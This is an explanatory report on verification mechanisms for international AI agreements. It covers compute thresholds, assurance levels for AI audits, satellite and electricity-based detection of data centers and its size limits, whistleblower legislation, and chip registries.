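# AI verification mechanisms ranked by intrusiveness and acceptability

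## What would be verified, and what intrusiveness, acceptability and assurance mean

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The New START treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, at which American and Russian officials could count the warheads on each other's missiles and the nuclear weapons on each other's bombers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attaches numbered seals to nuclear material and sends inspectors back to check them for tampering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats both as precedents for how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI.

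International proposals for such agreements had reached only the conceptual or early negotiating stage by April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the engineering that these proposals assume. A verification mechanism is a procedure or device that gives one party evidence on whether another is keeping an agreed rule. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. In a treaty between equals, each state has both roles.

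A state has little reason to accept limits if its rival can cheat undetected, so a lack of reliable verification can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise want. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles made more arms control agreements realistic and helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

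### Why the rules are mostly about chips

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone with access to the data and algorithms can copy them onto a drive, whereas compute depends on hardware housed in buildings. Ansari lists three properties that make compute the natural target for regulation: outsiders can detect large training runs because they draw a lot of power in physical facilities, governments can deny a buyer advanced chips, and computation comes in countable units. Chip production is also concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made logic chips finer than 14 nanometres, and three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated the most advanced production.

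The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. A training run is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters to fit data. Its size is a product of four numbers, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write out for auditors:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

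The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. Computing capacity is commonly measured in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. If an H100 has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them reach the threshold in about 29 days, and 1,000 in about 290 days.

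Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so a compute threshold can miss capable models. Fine-tuning, a short second round of training that can add capabilities to an existing model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. A developer could also train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays below. Developers can also move computation from training to use by letting a finished model work longer on each answer. They could also split up a training run. Ansari relays a RAND Corporation calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each.

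A deeper worry is that training may not need to happen in one place. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Ansari considers the strongest sceptical position to be Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing. Harack and colleagues grant most of this objection by assuming that decentralised training will work almost as well as centralised training and that algorithms will improve quickly. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data-center computation after a few years of serious work. Under these assumptions, the rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, and whether any government would accept that is a political question.

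### Three rules to test the mechanisms against

Whether a verification mechanism is useful depends on the rule it is meant to check. Three rules cover most cases, and each has some basis in existing law or practice or in published proposals.

Under a commitment to declare large training runs, each state, or each developer within it, reports every run above a compute threshold. The United States had a domestic version in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025. The verifier has to establish that the reported figures are accurate and that the list is complete. Completeness is much harder to establish because the verifier has to look for runs that nobody has reported. Ansari found that the American, European and British arrangements all relied on self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

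Under a cap, no party trains a model above an agreed size, or none does so without permission. The prover must show that no forbidden training happened in any building during the whole life of the agreement. Wasil and colleagues divide the possible violations into unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centers. This distinction is useful because a known data center can host a forbidden run, while an undeclared one is suspicious even before it is switched on.

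A pre-release testing rule requires a developer to let an outside party examine a model for dangerous capabilities before the public gets it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before deployment by agreement with their developers. The verifier needs access to the model, since counting chips does little to verify this rule. It also needs reason to believe that the tested version is the one customers later use, and a way to check models that a company uses internally and never releases.

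Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centers compute, including the first two, are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. They consider several gentler kinds of agreement, such as pooling resources for a common project, to be verifiable now.

### The parts of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how much a mechanism enters, exposes or controls what the inspected party would otherwise keep to itself. It covers several burdens that can vary separately.

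Physical entry is the most familiar form of intrusion. Wasil and colleagues describe a range from scheduled visits, through challenge inspections (short-notice visits that one party demands because it suspects a violation), to inspectors stationed permanently on site, as the START I treaty allowed at certain facilities.

How much information a mechanism exposes is a separate matter, since a data feed may reveal far more than a visit. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) contrasts human inspectors with software. An inspector perceives everything in the room and can recall it later, whereas both sides can examine a program line by line to confirm that it reports only the answer to the agreed question.

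A mechanism can also be intrusive by giving an outsider control over the prover's equipment. Most mechanisms only allow observation, but a few would let an outsider stop the machines. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its cryptographic licence expires. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor remotely, and Ansari expects states that import their chips to resist giving anyone else comparable power over their data centers.

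Duration matters because a three-week audit gives only a snapshot, while a permanent log records the company's decisions over time, including those unrelated to the agreement.

Finally, the verifier may be the prover's own regulator, an auditor the prover hires, an international body or a rival state. Disclosing training logs to a regulator is routine, but the same logs would give a rival state valuable intelligence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even with hired auditors, export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some of the material, and companies that share an auditor may fear that secrets will pass between them.

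Which of two mechanisms ranks as more intrusive can depend on which of these burdens one weighs. Avellar and Grunewald, who write about enforcing American export controls on chips, describe an on-site inspection in which officials enter a data center, read serial numbers off a random sample of chips and compare them with the records. They also describe a "compute provisioning audit", which requires no entry. A cloud provider reports twice a year how much computation each customer used, with supporting billing and usage records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the inspection "Invasive" and the audit "Relatively Invasive". That order is right if intrusiveness is judged by physical entry.

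The audit is more intrusive than the inspection if we judge them by the information they reveal instead. The inspector learns which chips are in the building, and the American authorities already have part of that information from export filings. The auditor learns who the customers are and how much computing each of them did, from which a competitor could infer that one of them had begun to train a large model. Avellar and Grunewald define a mechanism as "Invasive" if it requires *either* physical access *or* sensitive proprietary information about operations, so their milder rating for the audit looks generous. They could correctly reply that totals per customer reveal nothing about the content of the work, but its timing and scale are commercial secrets too.

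### Acceptability and assurance

Acceptability here means that a named state or company has shown by law, practice or statement that it would submit to a mechanism. An expert's opinion that a government *ought* to find a check tolerable does not count. Laws are usually better evidence than statements, though a state can withdraw its acceptance, as the United States did when it revoked Executive Order 14110 within fifteen months of issuing it. Evidence from practice can be narrow. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software for mutually private evaluations, and Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the trials so far covered only small systems outside production. Acceptance is also specific to the verifier, so a developer that admits British government testers has not shown whether it would admit Chinese ones.

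Assurance is how likely a mechanism is to detect, within a given time, a violation of a given size by an adversary of a given skill. A claim that a check "works" has no definite meaning unless it specifies all three.

A training run takes longer on fewer chips, which gives periodic checks more chance to catch it before it ends. If the only check is a report every six months, a run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s, which takes about a month, can begin and end between two reports. The verifier then learns of it only after the model exists. On 1,000 chips, the same run takes more than nine months, so a report will fall due while it is under way, provided that the cluster is on record. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early", arriving before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that the verifier would very probably catch the violation.

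Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers by skill. Commercial firms trying to save money or avoid paperwork will mostly look for weaknesses in software. Well-funded groups outside government can attack individual chips, for instance by disturbing their voltage or reading secrets from their power use. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but editing thousands of chips one at a time is implausible even for them. The greater danger from a state is that its agents insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing, because every chip in the production run would then carry it. Ansari concludes that verification hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers and ensures that tampering by states leaves traces an inspector can find later.

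Ratings therefore transfer poorly from one setting to another. Avellar and Grunewald include "well-resourced, state-linked entities" among the adversaries in their ratings, but these entities are buyers of American chips, whereas a state that is party to a treaty also controls the police, the power grid and the land registry around the data center. How much certainty to demand is also partly a political choice. According to Harack and colleagues, more certainty would require states to spend more money and accept less security, longer delays and slower computation.

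### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues have built the most explicit scale of assurance for AI, in a paper on audits of leading AI companies. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each defined by how long the audit lasts, how deep the auditors' access goes and what they could still miss. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, alongside the paper.

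| Level | Duration | What the auditors get | What can still escape them | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems and training runs | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; compute allocation records; staff interviews | Undisclosed runs; long-running concealment; problems outside the samples | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
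| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed compute accounts; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; a compromised chip supply | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice visits; several independent teams; destructive tests on sample chips | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

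The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is the important one for an agreement between rivals, because rival states fear deception and auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Those auditors can find mistakes, negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but at AAL-1 they take most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would still refuse to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They call only AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and say that verifying American and Chinese cooperation on safety standards might require it.

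The paper's summary describes both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically and organisationally feasible, but a later passage distinguishes them, calling AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 "infeasible" today. The paper marks the table's dates for these two levels as uncertain, and they depend on significant investment starting soon. For now, it recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two levels.

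An AAL-1 audit could support a modest version of the test-before-release rule. The example conclusion for that level is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Declarations and caps need at least AAL-3, where auditors could state that compute accounts show no undisclosed run above the threshold. The levels grade audits of a company that has given auditors access, so they do not cover a secret government facility with no link to that company. Because the scale defines access and confidence as rising together, it also has no place for a mechanism that would give high confidence with little access.

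### How published schemes sort the mechanisms

Wasil and colleagues call a visit to a data center "access-dependent", Avellar and Grunewald call it "Invasive", and Ansari calls it "currently deployable". These labels do not conflict, because they describe different properties of the visit.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose consent each needs. Five need little or none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They group these as national technical means, the arms-control term for monitoring that a state does by itself. Three more require the suspected state to let inspectors into data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, tracking the location of chips and having chips report forbidden uses, require agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers. A government can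 use this list to see which methods it could begin without a treaty. The list is much less useful for comparing how intrusive methods are, since it puts a count of chips and a review of a developer's source code in the same class. It also helps little with the third test case. Inspections of developers would touch on whether companies carry out evaluations properly, but Wasil and colleagues leave the verification of required model evaluations, and of how companies deploy models, to future work.

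Avellar and Grunewald sort mechanisms by the access they require, which comes closest to intrusiveness. "Not Invasive" mechanisms use information that is public or that the company already reports. "Relatively Invasive" ones need limited or remote access, but no continuing view of proprietary operations. "Invasive" ones need entry to the premises or sensitive operational information. A separate column rates effectiveness as low, medium or high, according to how easily three types of adversary (state-linked entities, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to resell chips) could evade the mechanism. Avellar and Grunewald assigned both sets of ratings by their own judgement, without empirical tests. They deliberately limited the selection to ten mechanisms that serve American export controls and could start within about a year, which excludes new chip designs and checks inside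 AI laboratories. The verifier is always the US Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter or an accredited auditor, so the ratings don't cover what changes when the verifier is a foreign rival.

Ansari has the broadest coverage, grading 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by technical readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas without a clear route to construction. The grades come from published literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, which are on-chip metering of computation, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches, are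 among the least mature. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years to reach enough of the world's chips.

A mechanism's readiness does not indicate what it exposes. Physical inspection gets the top readiness grade because it needs no new technology, even if the building's owner would object to it. Ansari discusses privacy and sovereignty at length, but they have almost no effect on the grades. The exception is the remote disabling of chips, which is graded twice, as "requires R&D" for its engineering and "speculative" for its politics.

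## Satellites, electricity records and informants

Inspectors can visit only the buildings they know about, so any agreement on data centers needs a way to find undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of a compute threshold into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering new chips into monitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. That search also requires the least permission, because a government can photograph another country from orbit, pay informants and study its own banks' records without the other country's consent.

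### Recognising a data center from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a building full of them needs equipment to remove it. In a satellite image, this cooling equipment most clearly distinguishes a data center from a warehouse. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and according to Koopmanschap and Barten it removes the heat through rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

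Analysts can also estimate a data center's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centers, has a model that uses this equipment to estimate a site's power. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the database, Epoch also uses building footprints, substation capacity and any chip counts the owner has disclosed. With these methods, Epoch estimates the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

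The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and anyone with a subscription to satellite images can follow the construction for much of that time. Infrared images can help show whether a finished building is running. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for concealed sites because heat is hard to mask, though they acknowledge that a violator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

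Electricity records can also help investigators find data centers, whose load is high, continuous and nearly flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also have flat loads, as do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 identified mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A 10 MW load therefore gives investigators a lead but does not identify a data center, let alone one used for AI. An analyst can use the total energy a site receives to estimate roughly how many operations its chips could have performed, but not what the operations were for.

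Satellite imagery and electricity records differ most in how much the verifier depends on the host state. A state can use satellites unilaterally. Aircraft and drones can capture centimetre-scale detail and side views, but only of the exterior, and the state below can refuse them its airspace. Electricity records belong to a utility, so a foreign verifier must obtain them through the host state or, as Wasil and colleagues note, by espionage. A government planning to cheat could bypass the utility by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that American policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make off-grid supply look normal.

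Other sensors add little to the search. Machines in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model, but this distinctive traffic stays on the building's internal network. Seismic and acoustic instruments could detect compressors and fans, even underground. Because someone has to place them near the site, they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

### How small a facility can be found

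Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect undisguised facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble equipment on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Its 100-kilowatt load doesn't stand out either, because the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

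The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin and comes mainly from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier identified every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Cooling towers offer some independent support for the figure, because they become economic only above 5 to 10 MW.

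A verifier also needs to know a classifier's false-alarm rate, not just its detection rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads across a million buildings, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier. They acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

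Epoch AI's database shows how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders have located. Epoch's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* gives 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents for 31 March 2026, or 26 percent. The earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 15 percent, based on 13 American sites holding about 2.5 million of a world total of roughly 15 million. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 percent of 20.2 million seems to combine the two counts. Epoch looks only for large sites, so the remainder does not measure how often its searches fail.

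Even 26 percent may overstate what satellites can find on their own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, third-party databases and social media posts among the ways its researchers first learn of a site. They then use satellite images and permits to study it. American companies advertise their data centers to investors and file for permits, but a state hiding a data center from a treaty partner would do neither. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Epoch also covers Chinese sites and published a report in November 2026 on a Huawei data center at Horinger, but a commercial site is much easier to study than a secret one.

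Researchers have had more success tracing chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners together. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

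The bound is loose, since a million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the second-largest on Epoch's list by computing capacity. It also assumes that a chip with a known owner cannot be in a hidden building. This is reasonable if the suspect is a smuggler, but a state could order a company with 500,000 recorded chips to move 20,000 of them to an undeclared site without changing the ownership records.

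All these estimates concern facilities that nobody has tried to disguise. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe the question as under-investigated. Combining satellites with electricity records should help in principle, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. The gain is smaller against a capable state, since an underground site with its own generator would defeat both methods.

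### What the limit means for a cap

The size of the smallest detectable facility matters because a larger facility can compute more before anyone intervenes. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The table extends the calculation to other facilities and to other caps in published proposals.

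| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the compute thresholds from eight proposals. Two of the proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Satellites could contribute much to enforcing that cap, because a violator who wanted results within a year would need a site of around 100 MW. Satellites would not be enough to enforce the cap of 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. A site just large enough for Clymer's classifier to find could complete a prohibited run in a month, and a site half that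 size, which the classifier might well miss, would take about two months. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips could exceed in a month in a building that could be mistaken for a supermarket.

Satellite photographs are most useful while a site is under construction, when they may give the verifier a year or more of warning about a new campus. A violator who fitted 10 MW of chips into an existing industrial building would leave much less to see. Once a site is running, even frequent photographs of its roof do not show whether the chips below are training a model or answering customers' questions.

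Better chips make these methods less effective, because the smallest site they can detect depends on its power use, not its computation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that density, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and perform 10²⁵ operations in under 13 days. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, which pushes regulators to lower the cap.

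A violator could also spread the work over several buildings. Apart from losses in communication, ten sites of 1,000 chips each would match one site of 10,000, and none would need a cooling tower. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a covert violator to do something like this, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on detecting secret data centers. If tracking kept every new chip inside monitored buildings, the search for secret data centers would only have to cover chips that existed when the agreement began.

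Satellite images are of almost no use in verifying a pre-release testing requirement, one of the three rules set out earlier. For a commitment to declare large training runs, they can reveal a site that is missing from the declarations, but they cannot show whether the reported size of a run is correct.

### Informants and financial records

An employee can report things that outsiders cannot see, such as what a building is for or whether a training run was larger than its operator declared. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they can check many kinds of claim. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement in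 2016.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before the US Congress, would apply the same percentages to violations of export controls. The Senate's text (reproduced in Congress.wiki, 2026) would require the Commerce Department to open a secure reporting portal and decide within 60 days whether a report is credible. Informants would not have to be American citizens and could stay anonymous, at least until they claimed an award. The bill excludes individuals on the American sanctions and export blacklists, but as worded, an unlisted engineer at a blacklisted Chinese company could still collect an award. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in a US district court for reinstatement and double back pay.

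The bill is aimed at smuggling, and its incentives would work poorly in a treaty. Awards come from fines the department collects. A foreign government training a forbidden model on its own chips would pay no such fine, so an informant who exposed it would earn nothing. The right to sue in an American court would also do little to protect an engineer in Shenzhen. The scheme could still help a verifier indirectly, since smuggled chips are among those most likely to be missing from any register. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, cited at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

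A House committee approved its version of the whistleblower bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, as Bill Sponsor records, and the Senate passed an amended text unanimously on 20 May. No House floor vote was on record by early December. That month, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the whistleblower bill was not among them.

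A separate proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation if they disclosed security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in November 2026. The act could help American regulators learn that a company had skipped a required test or hidden a training run. Neither bill creates a way for a rival government or an international body to receive such reports, although the chip bill would let the Commerce Department share them with foreign law enforcement.

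The assurance informants provide is hard to estimate because it depends on whether a particular person decides to take a risk. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state could keep the organisation small and cut its staff off from outside contact. They suggest regular interviews with employees as a partial remedy. Small facilities also employ fewer people, so there are fewer potential informants at about the size where satellites become unreliable.

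Spending may be harder to hide. Epoch puts the capital cost of the Omaha site at $9 billion, or about $45,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $450 million. Governments could require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs records, as they already require reports of suspicious transactions to combat money laundering. Wasil and colleagues describe one such report from the early 2010s that uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Buyers usually get around these checks by using shell companies, but a state that buys domestic chips through domestic banks does not need shell companies, because no foreign bank handles the payment.

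### Whether states accept being watched

Much of this monitoring does not require the watched state's consent. The Open Nuclear Network, a nongovernmental group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and Wasil and colleagues cite this as a precedent for watching data centers. It shows that outsiders can observe one of China's most sensitive sites, but it is not evidence that China consents. A government can do little about such monitoring except hide what it does not want photographed, unless it is willing to attack or blind satellites.

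Arms control treaties provide better evidence of consent. In Article XII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. The United States and Russia made the same two promises in Article X of New START. In 1996, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also forbids interference but lets states protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. China has not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. States have been less consistent in accepting observation aircraft. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

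None of these promises covers data centers. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments similar to those in START could make remote sensing of AI facilities more effective. The ban on concealment would probably help more than the ban on interference. A state can now bury a data center or put a roof over its cooling plant without breaking any rule, and an analyst who notices still has to show what is inside. Under a ban on concealment, hiding the facility would itself be a violation.

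Such a clause would be hard to draft for data centers, because companies have ordinary reasons to do many of the things that also hide a site. They generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and some cool their machines with river or sea water. The 1972 treaty dealt with a similar problem by exempting existing construction practices, but the same exemption for data centers would allow several of the best ways to hide one. Negotiators would have to be more specific, for instance by requiring owners to register large on-site generators or leave cooling equipment visible from above.

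Consenting to satellite monitoring also does not mean consenting to the other methods. A state that promises not to interfere with national technical means is not obliged to hand over its utilities' records. The treaties protect only monitoring that is consistent with international law, and no government has read them as permitting a rival to recruit its citizens. Using an informant does not require foreign officials to enter a site, but the informant can pass on anything he or she knows, including secrets unrelated to the agreement. Most governments would prosecute a citizen who sold such information to a rival state.

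## Chip registries and remote location checks

A verifier that cannot find a hidden data center may still be able to account for the chips that would fill it. Doing so requires a chip registry, a record of which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. No government has announced a complete registry, but manufacturers, exporters and customs offices already collect much of the information it would contain.

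### From the factory to the rack

Nvidia designs its chips and pays contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A registry entry could begin when a chip leaves the factory with a serial number and, in advanced AI chips, a unique cryptographic key that can prove the chip's identity. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, already requires certain factories to report every quarter on some of the designers they work for, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

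The chip may then change hands several times. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and the rest from resellers, a scattered network of small firms that work with a few large distributors. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter must file its details electronically. BIS and the customs service can read these filings, but the public cannot. If a foreign reseller later sells the server, tracing that sale usually requires help from the reseller or its government.

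Finally, the data center's operator installs the chip in a rack and adds it to an inventory. American rules do not require most buyers to keep such inventories for the government. Only a small class of approved foreign data centers, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep logs and report twice a year. BIS can therefore add up how many chips a company has received over the years, but it does not know how many the company still has or where they are. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS close this gap with a central registry of serial numbers and owners.

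A complete registry would show its holder how much computing capacity each company has, which is a commercial secret, and a hostile military could use the addresses as a list of targets. BIS is a natural holder for a registry that serves American export controls, but China would be very unlikely to accept it in that role under a treaty. Two rivals could instead keep separate registries and exchange cryptographic hashes of them, which are short codes that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. With a suitable hash, a verifier could ask for random entries and confirm that each was on the original list without seeing the rest.

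### Which chips a registry would cover

Registration is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each supplier gives a verifier a separate way to check a chipmaker's figures. For instance, if a chip needs five stacks of memory, a company that bought 5 million stacks cannot have made more than a million chips.

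A registry can record every chip and still list the wrong owner. CSIS relays an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A registry could have listed those companies as the owners.

Chips sold before registration began are a harder problem. About 20.2 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of March 2026, and they will not wear out soon. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of failures. At that rate, roughly 98 percent of a fleet would still be running after five years. Old chips will remain just as useful to a violator even as their share of the world's total shrinks. The previous section gave a million H100-equivalents as a loose upper bound on what might be unaccounted for, and a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁵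 operations in about seven hours.

The other large gap is Chinese production. American export filings do not cover AI chips made in China for Chinese customers, such as those designed by Huawei and Cambricon. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described reported efforts in 2025 to triple China's output of AI chips within a year. A treaty registry would need entries from Chinese factories, and the other side would need a way to check them, probably including factory visits.

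### Checking documents and customers

Avellar and Grunewald rate six mechanisms that check records, customers or locations without sending anyone into a data center.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Whether the paperwork for a shipment is consistent | Low | Not Invasive |
| Line-of-business cross-checks | Whether the declared use fits the customer's business | Low | Not Invasive |
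| Enhanced customer checks | Who really owns or controls the buyer | Medium | Not Invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether the seller did its checks properly | Medium | Not Invasive |
| Random return requests | Whether a chosen chip is still in the permitted country | High | Relatively Invasive |
| Delay-based location | How far a working chip can be from a known server | High | Not Invasive |

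In a documentation check, an auditor picks chips at random and follows each one through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. The method has a low rating because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure companies. Nvidia and the server builders are also not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the checks are mainly useful for confirming that American companies are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

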